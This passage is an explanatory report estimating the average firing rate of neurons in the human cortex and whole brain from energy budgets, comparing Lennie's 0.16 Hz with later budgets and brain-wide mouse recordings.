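| Part of the cost | How Lennie estimated it | ATP per spike |
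|---|---|---|
| Currents in the receiving neurons | 17,500 synapses, half of which release neurotransmitter, at about 1.4 × 10^5 ATP each | 1.2 × 10^9 |
| Carrying the spike through the neuron | 100 mm of axon and 10 mm of dendrite, plus the cell body | 9.2 × 10^8 |
| Releasing and recycling neurotransmitter | 2.3 × 10^4 ATP for each vesicle released | 2.1 × 10^8 |
| Total | The parts add up to slightly less because of rounding | 2.4 × 10^9 |

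A spike in the human cortex uses about 3.3 times as much energy as one in a rat. Spikes use a lot of energy mainly because each one reaches thousands of other cells. Currents in those receiving neurons account for 52% of the total, and the axon accounts for another 33%.

The estimate of 17,500 synapses per neuron may be too high. Multiplied by Lennie's 19 billion neurons, it gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses in the cortex, more than twice the counts of 1.4 to 1.5 × 10^14 described earlier. Halving the number of synapses would reduce the energy needed for a spike by about 30%.

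### From energy supply to firing rate

Lennie estimated the energy supply from measurements of how much glucose the living human cortex uses. Each molecule of glucose yields about 30 ATP.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the cortex | 190,000 mm² × 2.5 mm, at 1 gram per cm³ | 475 g |
| Total supply | 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute × 30 ATP × 475 g | 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute |
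| Share for the sodium-potassium pump | About 50% of the supply | 1.7 × 10^21 ATP per minute |
| Resting potentials of neurons | 1.9 × 10^10 cells × 8.6 × 10^8 ATP per second × 60 | 9.8 × 10^20 ATP per minute |
| Resting potentials of glia | 1.8 × 10^10 cells × 3.1 × 10^8 ATP per second × 60 | 3.3 × 10^20 ATP per minute |
| Left for spikes | The pump's share minus about 1.3 × 10^21 for all resting potentials | 3.9 × 10^20 ATP per minute |

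The 50% share comes from experiments in which researchers blocked the pump with a drug such as ouabain and saw energy use fall by about half. The other half goes to upkeep and, in small part, to releasing and recycling neurotransmitter.

Since the remaining 3.9 × 10^20 ATP is available only to the pump, Lennie divides it by the part of a spike's cost that the pump pays. That is 2.2 × 10^9 ATP, the full 2.4 × 10^9 minus neurotransmitter release and recycling:

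3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike × 1.9 × 10^10 neurons × 60 seconds) ≈ 0.16 Hz

At this rate, spikes and their effects use about 13% of the cortex's energy, and resting potentials use 38%.

The energy left for spikes is the small difference between two much larger estimates, so a modest error in either changes the answer a lot. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts the supply at 1.94 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second, about a third below Lennie's figure. With Lennie's other numbers unchanged, resting potentials would then use more than the pump's entire share, leaving nothing for spikes. The cortex does produce spikes, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

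Evidence from anaesthesia suggests that spikes use more than 13% of the cortex's energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski point out that deep anaesthesia blocks neural signalling and halves the brain's energy use. If signalling used half of the cortex's energy and each spike used 2.4 × 10^9 ATP, the average rate would be about 0.6 Hz. This estimate is rough because the halving applies to the whole brain, and anaesthesia may also reduce energy use unrelated to signalling.

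### Why the human limit is lower than the rat limit

The middle of the rat range, 4.25 Hz, is about 27 times Lennie's rate for humans. A human spike takes more energy, which explains a factor of about 3.4. Rat cortex also has about 1.5 times as much energy per neuron as human cortex, even though it has more than twice as many neurons per gram.

The remaining factor of about five comes from the energy used regardless of firing rate. In the rat calculation, about two-thirds of the energy is left for spikes, compared with 13% in Lennie's. This is partly because larger neurons need more energy to maintain their resting potentials. But Lennie also assumes that upkeep takes about half of the energy, compared with only about a quarter in the rat calculation. Howarth and colleagues cite upkeep estimates of 25% for rodent cortex and 50% for the whole brain, so comparing the two calculations probably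 exaggerates the difference between the species.

Other evidence suggests that neurons fire more slowly in larger brains. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) describes a relationship, estimated from glucose use, in which the average rate scales as grey matter volume to the power −0.15. A tenfold increase in volume would then lower the rate by about 29%. The article also cites average rates for excitatory cortical neurons of 4.3 Hz in awake, resting rats and 1.15 Hz in humans. The lower rate in humans is consistent with Lennie's argument, but it is still about seven times Lennie's estimate.

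### How few neurons can be active

Lennie also tested a set of assumptions that all make spikes cheaper or the energy supply larger:

- Only 25% of synapses release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, instead of 50%.
- A quarter of the axons have an insulating layer of myelin, which lowers the cost of carrying a spike.
- Axons and dendrites are 25% thicker than in rodents.
- The cortex uses 0.50 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, instead of 0.40.
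- The pump receives 60% of the energy, instead of 50%.

Together, these changes raise the sustainable rate to 0.94 Hz. The recordings from sleeping patients described earlier averaged about 0.7 Hz across both cell types, which is below 0.94 Hz but well above 0.16 Hz.

Much higher averages would require implausible amounts of energy. Under Lennie's main assumptions, a tenfold increase to 1.6 Hz would more than double the cortex's energy use (87% + 10 × 13% = 217%). The cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, so at an average of 1.8 Hz it would use more energy than the whole brain does now. At 13 Hz, it would use more than the whole body. The rates of 20 Hz or more in some monkey studies therefore can't be typical of the entire human cortex, unless Lennie's estimates of the energy used by spikes are far too high.

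A low average still allows some neurons to fire quickly. Lennie defines a strong signal as 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, which is a rate of 50 Hz. If all the other neurons are silent, the share that can signal this strongly at one time is:

0.16 Hz ÷ 50 Hz = 0.0032, or about 1 neuron in 312

About 60 million neurons in the human cortex could signal at 50 Hz if the others were completely silent. That number falls quickly if the others fire even occasionally. With a background rate of 0.1 Hz, only about 1 neuron in 830 could signal at 50 Hz.

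A larger share of neurons can fire at 50 Hz in a small area of the cortex. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to watching a rich, flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that the extra energy would raise the average rate there to 0.80 Hz, enough for 1 neuron in 63 to fire at 50 Hz.

Lennie then considered a higher starting rate for the visual cortex of 3 Hz, the average recorded from 230 neurons in lightly anaesthetised macaques looking at a uniform field. From that baseline, a 50% rise in energy use would support an extra 2 Hz, or 1 neuron in 25 firing at 50 Hz. Lennie thought 1 in 63 was more likely, because electrode recordings tend to over-represent active cells.

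### Why costly spikes favour sparse codes

A sparse code represents information with a small share of neurons active at any moment. In 1969 Horace Barlow introduced the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to represent the same information with fewer spikes. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) added energy to this idea by asking what share of neurons should be active to give the most information per unit of energy.

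A group of 100 neurons shows the trade-off. Suppose each neuron uses 1 unit of energy at rest and an extra 100 units when active. The number of possible activity patterns determines how many bits of information the group can represent, and each extra bit requires twice as many patterns.

| Active neurons | Possible patterns | Information | Energy | Bits per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 bits | 200 units | 33 |
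| 3 | 161,700 | 17.3 bits | 400 units | 43 |
| 50 | About 10^29 | 96.3 bits | 5,100 units | 19 |

Activating 50 of the 100 neurons allows the most patterns, but it uses almost 13 times as much energy as activating three and represents less than six times as much information. Activating only one is also inefficient, because the 99 resting neurons still use energy while adding little information.

For a large population, Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2017), in *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches*, give Levy and Baxter's result as a formula. Here p is the share of neurons that are active, and r is the cost of keeping a neuron at rest divided by the extra cost of making it active:

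efficiency = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] ÷ (p + r)

The top of the fraction is the information per neuron, and the bottom is the energy per neuron. Setting the derivative to zero shows that efficiency is highest when (1 − p)^(1 + r) = p^r. The best share of active neurons falls as activity becomes more expensive:

| Extra cost of an active neuron, relative to rest | Most efficient share of active neurons |
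|---|---|
| Equal | 38% |
| 10 times | 16% |
| 100 times | 3.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.5% |

By Lennie's estimates, 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds take about 140 times as much energy as keeping the neuron at rest for that time. The formula then gives 2.6%, close to the 3% that Lennie reports. Attwell and Laughlin predicted from their estimates of energy use in rodents that at most 15% of neurons are active at once. Laughlin and Sejnowski give a range of 1% to 16% across estimates.

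These percentages describe the most efficient code, but the energy supply may not be able to support that code across the whole cortex. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) treats Attwell and Laughlin's 15% as the most the brain's energy supply can sustain, but their abstract presents it as a way to reduce energy use and get more computing power from a fixed number of neurons. The most efficient rate can be very different from the highest sustainable one. If 3% of neurons fired at 50 Hz, the average would be 1.5 Hz, about nine times the rate that Lennie thinks the human cortex can sustain.

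The efficiency argument is also based on how many patterns a group of neurons could produce, whether or not the brain can use them, and its simple version leaves out noise. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* describes later models of sensory neurons, with different goals, in which penalizing energy use still shifts responses toward lower firing rates. But Laughlin and Sejnowski caution that the predicted shares are hard to test because researchers lack good techniques for deciphering sparse codes.

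Lennie reconciles the two limits by proposing that only part of the cortex is strongly active at any time. If 3% of neurons in active areas fire at 50 Hz, those areas can make up at most about a tenth of the cortex. The brain would then need a way to direct energy to the areas a task requires, and Lennie suggests that attention may partly serve this purpose.

Changes in blood flow partly support this idea. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, explain that total flow to the brain stays roughly constant while blood vessels send more to active areas. However, oxygen supply in those areas rises much more than oxygen use. The extra blood may protect the cells farthest from a vessel, so a local rise in flow doesn't by itself show that active neurons were short of energy.

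## How far can the energy limit be trusted?

The energy supply of the human cortex probably limits its average firing rate to somewhere between 0.2 and 2 Hz. A modest correction to the energy supply, or to the energy used to maintain resting potentials, can change Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz severalfold. Later energy budgets assign less energy to each spike, and some also assign less to upkeep. Both changes raise the limit, but an average of 4 Hz, which some popular accounts give, still seems to require more energy than the human cortex has.

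### How sensitive is the 0.16 Hz estimate?

Resting potentials take about three-quarters of the energy that Lennie assigns to the sodium-potassium pump, which leaves about a quarter for spikes. If the energy supply were 1% larger, the amount left for spikes would rise by more than 4%. If resting potentials used 30% more energy than estimated, nothing would be left for spikes.

Lennie's supplement changes one assumption at a time:

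| Assumption | Main value | Alternative | Sustainable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump's share of the energy | 50% | 40% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pump's share of the energy | 50% | 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use, micromoles per gram per minute | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 Hz |
| Thickness of axons and dendrites | Same as in rodents | 25% thicker, same total volume | 0.26 Hz |
| Synapses that fail to release neurotransmitter | 50% | 20% | 0.12 Hz |
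| Synapses that fail to release neurotransmitter | 50% | 80% | 0.24 Hz |
| Neurons per cubic millimetre | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.23 Hz |
| Axons within the cortex | No myelin | All myelinated | 0.18 Hz |

Uncertainty about the energy supply has a large effect on the estimated sustainable rate. Published values for the pump's share range from 40% to 60%, which changes the rate fifteenfold, and the highest published value for glucose use triples it. Lennie's conclusion that no single source of uncertainty has a large effect on the result holds for myelin, but not for the energy supply.

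The conclusion is easier to defend in absolute terms, because no single change to the assumptions raises the rate above 0.51 Hz. But several could be wrong at once, and with a pump share of 60% and glucose use of 0.60, the same calculation gives about 0.71 Hz.

The energy needed to maintain resting potentials is also uncertain, so Lennie's limit could be too high or too low. Lennie assumed that neurons' membranes leak less than most experiments suggest, and more leakage would leave less energy for spikes. But MIT News describes a comparison of mammals in which human neurons had far fewer ion channels than expected for the volume of tissue. The researchers suggest that this saves energy, which the brain could use for more complex synaptic connections or faster firing. If it halved the energy each neuron uses at rest, Lennie's limit would rise to about 0.35 Hz.

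### Spikes cost less than early budgets assumed

During a spike, sodium flows into the neuron and potassium flows out. If both flow at the same time, their effects on the voltage partly cancel, so more sodium must enter to produce the same spike. The pump then has to remove the extra sodium. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on squid axons implied that about four times the minimum amount of sodium enters.

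Akst's *Neurons don't waste energy* describes how Henrik Alle and colleagues tested this factor of four in 2009. They recorded the shape of spikes in axons from the rat hippocampus, then replayed that shape to small patches of membrane and measured the currents. The sodium and potassium currents barely overlapped, and a spike used only 1.3 times the minimum energy. Alle cautioned that the result came from one type of axon. In the same year, Brett Carter and Bruce Bean measured a factor of 1.24 in cortical pyramidal cells. Howarth and colleagues used that figure to revise the rodent energy budget.

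Lennie's estimate includes the old factor of four. A 100-millimetre axon with a diameter of 0.3 micrometres has a membrane area of about 9.4 × 10^−4 square centimetres. At the standard capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, changing its voltage by 100 millivolts takes 9.4 × 10^−11 coulombs. Four times that is 3.8 × 10^−10 coulombs, the charge Lennie used.

Replacing the factor of 4 with 1.24 reduces the energy needed to carry a spike through the neuron by 69%, from 9.2 × 10^8 to about 2.9 × 10^8 ATP. The pump's energy use per spike then falls from 2.2 × 10^9 to about 1.6 × 10^9 ATP, and the sustainable rate rises from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz. The increase is small because the currents in receiving neurons account for most of the energy use. Even if carrying a spike used no energy, the limit would be only about 0.27 Hz.

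Another correction may work in the opposite direction. Larios and colleagues note that energy budgets may underestimate the energy needed to recycle vesicles, because nerve endings become much worse at retrieving vesicles when researchers block ATP production. Doubling Lennie's figure for neurotransmitter release and recycling would raise the estimated energy per spike by about 12% after the correction for efficient spikes.

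In rats, the revised energy estimates allow much faster firing. Howarth and colleagues assumed an average of 4 Hz, as in the original budget, and calculated that signalling would use 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Maintaining resting potentials uses 20% of that, or 4.1 micromoles, so each hertz adds another 4.1. The measured supply is 33 to 50 micromoles. Rat cortex could sustain about 5 to 8 Hz if upkeep uses a quarter of that supply, or about 3 to 5 Hz if it uses half.

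### How much energy goes to upkeep?

The share of energy assumed to go to upkeep matters even more in humans. Lennie left about half of the cortex's energy for upkeep and other work outside the pump, while several later budgets leave much less.

*Cortical energy demands of signaling and nonsignaling components in brain are conserved across mammalian species and activity levels* (Hyder et al., 2013) combined energy costs with measured neuronal activity in rats. One fixed set of costs could account for the rats' glucose use in states ranging from no electrical activity to sensory stimulation. The study then applied these costs to humans, estimating their neuronal activity from brain waves. Processes other than signalling, including maintaining resting potentials, used only about 20% of the energy in the awake cortex.

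That calculation used firing rates as inputs, so it doesn't provide an independent rate for humans. But its split of energy use can be combined with Lennie's figures. The energy supply is about 3.0 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second, and a spike uses about 1.8 × 10^9 ATP after correcting for efficient spikes. If 80% of the supply went to spikes and their effects, the sustainable rate would be about 1.4 Hz.

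A 2018 budget for human grey and white matter, by Yu and colleagues, comes to a similar result. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, summarize its shares:

| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Resting potentials | 20% | 58% |
| Upkeep | 11% | 24% |

In grey matter, synaptic transmission takes 49% of the energy and action potentials only 9%. White matter consists mainly of myelinated axons and has few synapses, so it uses most of its energy whether or not neurons fire. An energy limit on firing in the cortex should therefore be based on the energy supply of grey matter alone.

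Jamadar and colleagues also cite the budget's estimate that synaptic transmission by excitatory neurons uses 1.58 × 10^9 ATP per second at 1 Hz. Scaling this to all signalling gives 1.58 × 10^9 × 70 ÷ 49, or about 2.3 × 10^9 ATP per spike. If 70% of Lennie's supply is available for signalling, the sustainable rate is about 0.9 Hz. If the 1.58 × 10^9 already includes the ATP used for other signalling, the rate is about 1.3 Hz.

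Yu and colleagues inferred a rate of about 1.2 Hz in awake human cortex by comparing their estimates of energy use with magnetic resonance measurements of metabolism. This inferred rate is better evidence than an assumed one, but it still depends on the estimated energy per spike.

*The restless brain* reports that various estimates assign 60% to 80% of the brain's energy to signalling triggered by spikes, but urges caution about the basis for those estimates. The energy used for upkeep is still uncertain, and Howarth and colleagues call this uncertainty the most likely reason that their predicted energy use differs from measurements.

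Levy and Calvert (2021) divided the costs differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They estimated that the cortex uses about 3.5 watts for communication, which includes carrying spikes and releasing neurotransmitter, and about 0.1 watts for computation. They assumed an average firing rate of 1 Hz, so their budget can't confirm that rate.

### Why one budget allows 9.6 Hz

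Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020), in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, derived a maximum average of 9.6 Hz for the human cortex, sixty times Lennie's figure. The two calculations start with similar energy supplies. Georgiev and colleagues use 4.4 watts, only about a fifth more than Lennie. They subtract 0.36 watts for the resting potentials of neurons and 0.41 watts for glia, then divide the rest by the energy that all the cortex's neurons would need to fire once:

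(4.43 − 0.36 − 0.41) watts ÷ 0.38 joules ≈ 9.6 Hz

The calculation leaves no energy for upkeep. Reserving 25% to 50% of the supply lowers the limit to between 3.8 and 6.7 Hz.

The energy budget also includes too few signals at synapses. Each spike releases 1,875 vesicles of neurotransmitter, but the budget includes only 578 inputs per spike, the number that Georgiev and colleagues estimate a neuron needs to fire. Every release affects a receiving neuron, even if that neuron is outside the cortex. Counting all 1,875 raises the energy per spike by almost half and, with upkeep included, lowers the limit to between 2.6 and 4.6 Hz.

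The largest remaining difference is in how much sodium enters the axon. Georgiev and colleagues measured mouse axons, which averaged 79 millimetres long, and assumed that myelin covers all but 1.8% of their length. They calculated that about 1.1 × 10^8 sodium ions enter during a spike. Lennie's supplement describes a simulation by Michael Häusser and Arnd Roth in which a fully myelinated 100-millimetre axon took in 1.8 × 10^9 ions, only a quarter less than one without myelin. With the simulation's ion count, the limit falls to between 1.3 and 2.2 Hz.

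Georgiev and colleagues say that 9.6 Hz is consistent with an average of 12.9 Hz recorded in the visual cortex of awake monkeys. But 12.9 Hz is above their own maximum, and electrode recordings tend to over-represent active cells. The monkey data therefore only weakly support such a high average across the human cortex.

### Does every species spend the same energy per neuron?

Comparing species is another way to estimate the human rate. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. She concluded that neurons have a roughly fixed energy budget, whatever their size.

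The similarity is weaker in the cortex alone. From the same data, Georgiev and colleagues calculate that cortical energy use per neuron is 271 picowatts in humans, 286 in mice and 485 in rats.

Neurons with similar energy budgets can fire at different rates. The human cortex has about 1.6 times as much mass per neuron as the rat cortex and three times as much as the mouse cortex. If synapses are equally dense in all three species, a spike in a human neuron must reach more synapses on the same or a smaller energy budget.

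This allows a rough estimate if the energy used per spike grows in proportion to the tissue per neuron and spikes take the same share of energy in each species. Human neurons should then fire at about 36% of the rat rate and 31% of the mouse rate. Georgiev and colleagues cite spontaneous averages of 3.28 Hz in rats and 1.88 Hz in mice, which would correspond to 1.2 and 0.6 Hz in humans. Any bias toward active cells in the rodent recordings would make both estimates too high.

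### What the cerebellum's budget allows

The fixed energy budget applies only within a given brain structure. Herculano-Houzel found that an average neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny granule cells.

Howarth and colleagues worked out an energy budget for the rat cerebellar cortex, cell type by cell type. They used measured firing rates for most types but had to assume 3 Hz for granule cells.

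| | Purkinje cell | Granule cell |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling energy per cell | 8.19 × 10^9 ATP per second | 1.32 × 10^8 ATP per second |
| Share spent on action potentials | 52% | 10% |
| Share spent on currents from incoming signals | 38% | 17% |
| Share spent on the resting potential | 9% | 71% |
| Share of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, all cells of the type | 15% | 67% |

One Purkinje cell uses 62 times as much energy as one granule cell, but rats have 274 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. Doubling the rate of Purkinje cells from 50 to 100 Hz would therefore raise the total signalling energy by only 8%. The brain's energy supply can sustain firing at tens of hertz in these cells because there are so few of them.

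Purkinje cells probably use an even smaller share of the energy in humans, who have about 2,500 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. If each type of cell used as much energy per cell as it does in rats, Purkinje cells would together use about one-fortieth as much as granule cells. The true share is probably higher if human Purkinje cells are larger than those of rats.

Granule cells use a lot of energy even when they are quiet, mostly to maintain the resting potential of their long, thin axons. Raising their average firing rate by 1 Hz adds about 0.7 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute to the cerebellar total of 12.8. That is an increase of 5.5%, although Howarth and colleagues give 1.1%. The higher figure is consistent with their other result, that doubling the rate from 3 to 6 Hz adds 17%.

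The energy supply is therefore a poor guide to how often granule cells fire. The cerebellum of an awake rat uses 20.5 micromoles in total. If upkeep takes 25%, granule cells could average about 6.7 Hz. If it takes 50%, the other energy needs exceed the supply even if granule cells never fire. The patch recordings described earlier, which suggest an average of about 1 Hz, are much more informative.

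### What fast-spiking interneurons cost

Spikes in fast-spiking cells are less energy-efficient. Howarth and colleagues use a sodium factor of 2 for Purkinje cells, compared with 1.24 for cortical pyramidal cells, and Carter and Bean found a factor of about 2 in fast-spiking cortical interneurons. The sodium channels in these cells don't fully close before the voltage falls, so sodium is still entering as potassium leaves. For the same area of membrane, a spike in a fast-spiking cell takes about 1.6 times as much energy as one in a pyramidal cell.

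An interneuron's spike can still use less energy in total. Interneurons usually have shorter axons, and receiving their signals takes less energy. An excitatory signal lets in sodium, while most inhibitory signals move chloride. Howarth and colleagues estimate that restoring chloride takes under 1% of the energy needed to restore an equivalent change in sodium, and they leave it out of their calculation.

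The energy used per spike doesn't seem to rise much at high firing rates. In Carter and Bean's experiments, the sodium factor changed very little at rates up to 300 Hz. An interneuron firing at 100 Hz would therefore use roughly 100 times as much energy on spikes as one firing at 1 Hz. Yu and colleagues attributed 15% to 20% of the cortex's glucose oxidation to inhibitory neurons and glia combined, so inhibitory neurons alone must account for less.

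Lennie calculated that if spikes in non-pyramidal cells used half as much energy as those in pyramidal cells, the sustainable rate would rise only to 0.17 Hz. That calculation weights non-pyramidal cells by their number, about 10% to 15% of cortical neurons. Weighting them by their share of the spikes would be better. In the recordings from sleeping patients, interneurons produced about two-thirds of all spikes. If each interneuron spike used half as much energy as a pyramidal spike, the average energy per spike would fall by a third and the limit would rise to 0.24 Hz.

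### How much does mental effort add?

Jamadar and colleagues conclude from brain-imaging studies that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during goal-directed thinking than at rest. Activity rises in the regions a task engages and falls in the default mode network, a group of regions more active when a person isn't focused on a task.

A 5% increase in energy use could raise firing rates more if spikes currently use a smaller share of the energy. In Lennie's budget, spikes use 13%, so putting the entire increase into them would raise the average rate by almost 40%, from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz. In the 2018 budget, signalling uses 70%, so the average would rise by about 7%, or less than 0.1 Hz.

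The average can hide large changes in one area. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings from barrel cortex in which neurons fired at 3.8 Hz during sleep and 7.8 Hz while the animal ran through a textured environment.

### Why popular accounts still give 4 Hz

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, an article about the human brain, states that "our neurons" fire at an average of 4 Hz. Attwell and Laughlin assumed the same rate in their rodent energy budget, and Howarth and colleagues kept it when they updated the estimate of energy used per spike in 2012.

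Reviews then repeated the resulting percentages. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, for example, gives the shares of energy that neurons use "assuming an average firing rate of 4 Hz". A reader can easily mistake that assumption for a measurement, or forget that it applied to rodents.

By Lennie's estimates of energy use, corrected to account for efficient spikes, an average firing rate of 4 Hz would require about 2.7 times the human cortex's entire energy supply, even if upkeep used no energy.

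### The range that current budgets allow

The budgets differ in whether they produce a firing rate or start from one. The last column gives the limits recalculated above.

| Budget | Tissue | Average rate | Origin of the rate | Recalculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie | Human cortex | 0.16 Hz | Derived from the energy supply | 0.22 Hz with efficient spikes |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cerebral cortex | 4 Hz | Assumed | 3–8 Hz |
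| Hyder and colleagues | Rat and human cortex | Varies with brain state | Measured in rats, estimated from brain waves in humans | About 1.4 Hz in humans |
| Yu and colleagues | Human grey matter | About 1.2 Hz | Inferred from metabolic measurements | 0.9–1.3 Hz |
| Georgiev and colleagues | Human cortex | 9.6 Hz | Derived from the energy supply | 1.3–2.2 Hz |
| Levy and Calvert | Human cortex | 1 Hz | Assumed | – |

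The two most important uncertainties, upkeep and glucose use, can be varied together. The next table uses Lennie's resting costs for neurons and glia, about 1.15 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second, and 1.77 × 10^9 ATP for each spike:

| Glucose use, micromoles per gram per minute | Upkeep 50% | Upkeep 25% | Upkeep 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (used by Georgiev and colleagues) | 0.07 Hz | 0.43 Hz | 0.63 Hz |
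| 0.40 (Lennie's main value) | 0.20 Hz | 0.62 Hz | 0.86 Hz |
| 0.60 (highest value that Lennie cites) | 0.62 Hz | 1.26 Hz | 1.62 Hz |

These limits still rely on Lennie's figure of 17,500 synapses per neuron, about twice what other counts imply. Halving that number raises the middle value from 0.62 to about 1.0 Hz. The highest value becomes 2.7 Hz, but only if upkeep, glucose use and the number of synapses all have values that allow fast firing.

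A reasonable range for the average firing rate in the human cortex is therefore roughly 0.2 to 2 Hz. Values near 1 Hz fit the newer energy budgets better than 0.16 Hz does. The average across both cell types in sleeping patients, about 0.7 Hz, is well within this range.

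## What is the average spike rate of the whole brain?

The human brain's per-neuron average is probably about 1 Hz, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 3 Hz. At 1 Hz, the whole brain produces roughly 85 billion spikes a second. The synapse-weighted average is probably about 0.9 Hz, with a range of 0.2 to 3 Hz. The two values happen to be close, but the per-neuron average depends mostly on granule cells in the cerebellum, while the synapse-weighted average depends mostly on the cortex.

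Both estimates come from adding up the contributions of the main cell types. Neither of the simpler methods, scaling up a rate from the cortex or averaging recordings from many regions, properly accounts for granule cells.

### Scaling up from the cortex

AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* starts from Lennie's estimate of 0.16 Hz for the cortex. A spike takes more energy in a neuron with more membrane, and AI Impacts expects membrane area to be roughly proportional to volume. It therefore treats energy use as proportional to volume times firing rate, which gives:

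whole-brain rate = cortex's share of volume × cortical rate ÷ cortex's share of energy

The cortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume in this calculation and uses 44% of its energy:

0.80 × 0.16 Hz ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.29 Hz

With a high value of 1 Hz for the cortex, the result is 1.82 Hz.

The problem is that the 80% and the 44% describe different amounts of tissue. The 80% comes from anatomical measurements published in 1981, which put the neocortex at 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres. The 44% comes from Lennie, who calculated that 475 grams of cortex, only about 37% of the brain's weight, use 34 of the brain's 77 milligrams of glucose per minute. The 1981 measurements give a cortex about twice as large as Lennie's, probably because they include the white matter under it.

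With a volume share of 37%, the estimate falls to 0.13 Hz and the high estimate to 0.84 Hz. Using the larger volume throughout gives almost the same answer. At Lennie's rate of glucose use, 1,006.5 grams of cortex would need 72 milligrams of glucose per minute, or 94% of the brain's supply, so the estimate becomes 0.80 × 0.16 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.14 Hz.

The mismatch also implies that a gram of cortex uses 45% less energy than an average gram of brain, but measurements show that it uses more. BioNumbers lists 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for mammalian neocortex and 21 for the whole brain. With those values, the formula gives only 0.07 to 0.10 Hz.

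Correcting the volume doesn't fix the method, because much of the brain's energy doesn't go to spikes. In Lennie's budget, spikes use 13% of the cortex's energy. That share could be 5% or 50% in the rest of the brain, and the formula would give the same firing rate either way.

The formula weights each region by its volume, so the result also isn't a per-neuron average. If granule cells fired 1 Hz faster, the per-neuron average would rise by about 0.8 Hz, but a volume-weighted average would rise by about 0.1 Hz, because the cerebellum is small.

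AI Impacts checks its estimate against recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, which averaged about 3 to 18 Hz. It divides these rates by ten, assuming that electrodes miss the 90% of neurons that are silent, and gets 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. But in the juxtacellular recordings described earlier, only about 13% of neurons in mouse barrel cortex were nearly silent. The visual cortex experiments selected cells that responded to visual stimuli, so some correction is reasonable, but there is little reason to choose a factor of ten.

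AI Impacts calls both arguments relatively weak and gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz for the average neuron. That range is plausible for the cortex but less well supported for the whole brain, because neither argument uses evidence about granule cells.

### Averaging recordings from many regions

The largest set of recordings comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 699 Neuropixels probes that 12 laboratories inserted into 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. The probes covered 279 brain areas and yielded 621,733 units, each a group of spikes that sorting software assigned to one source.

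A unit can include spikes from more than one neuron. Only 75,708 units, or 12%, passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron, which required large enough spikes, few missing spikes and few spikes too close together to come from one cell. An average of all the units would include groups of neurons, whose combined rates are higher than a single neuron's, but using only the well-isolated units would leave out most of the cells near each probe.

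*Neural Timescale Analysis*, an anonymous online dashboard that doesn't name its dataset, gives a rough indication of the typical rate in such recordings. It reports a median of 4.3 Hz during spontaneous activity for 23,660 units in 199 regions. But it includes only units whose activity over time fits a smooth mathematical curve. Neurons that rarely fire produce noisy data and are more likely to be excluded, so the median for all neurons in those regions is probably lower.

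*Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* (Shi, Zeraati et al., 2025) did a similar analysis of the International Brain Laboratory data and found a good fit for only 41% of 27,960 well-isolated neurons. Of the neurons it used to compare the major divisions of the brain, 82% were in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. In the human brain, about 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum.

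The sampling method helps explain this imbalance. The laboratories placed their probes on a grid, which would sample neurons in proportion to their numbers if each probe detected every cell it passed. But a recording site can separate only a few cells, however many surround it, so the sample depends more on a region's volume than on its number of neurons. Meshulam and colleagues also caution that spike sorting may be harder where cell bodies are densely packed, as in the granule cell layer.

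If a probe records 100 cortical neurons that average 4 Hz, ten Purkinje cells that average 60 Hz, and no granule cells, the sample average is 9.1 Hz. Weighting these rates by the number of each cell type in the human brain, and adding granule cells at 1 Hz, lowers the average to about 1.6 Hz.

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), ten laboratories aimed probes at the same location and found no significant differences between laboratories in firing rates. That is good evidence that the measurements are repeatable, but all the laboratories used the same type of probe and sorting software, so they would miss the same cells.

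The average also depends on which animals the sample includes. Zang, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, combined part of the brain-wide map with new recordings from older mice. Firing rates rose with age in the hippocampus, the striatum and several other areas, but fell in two areas of the thalamus.

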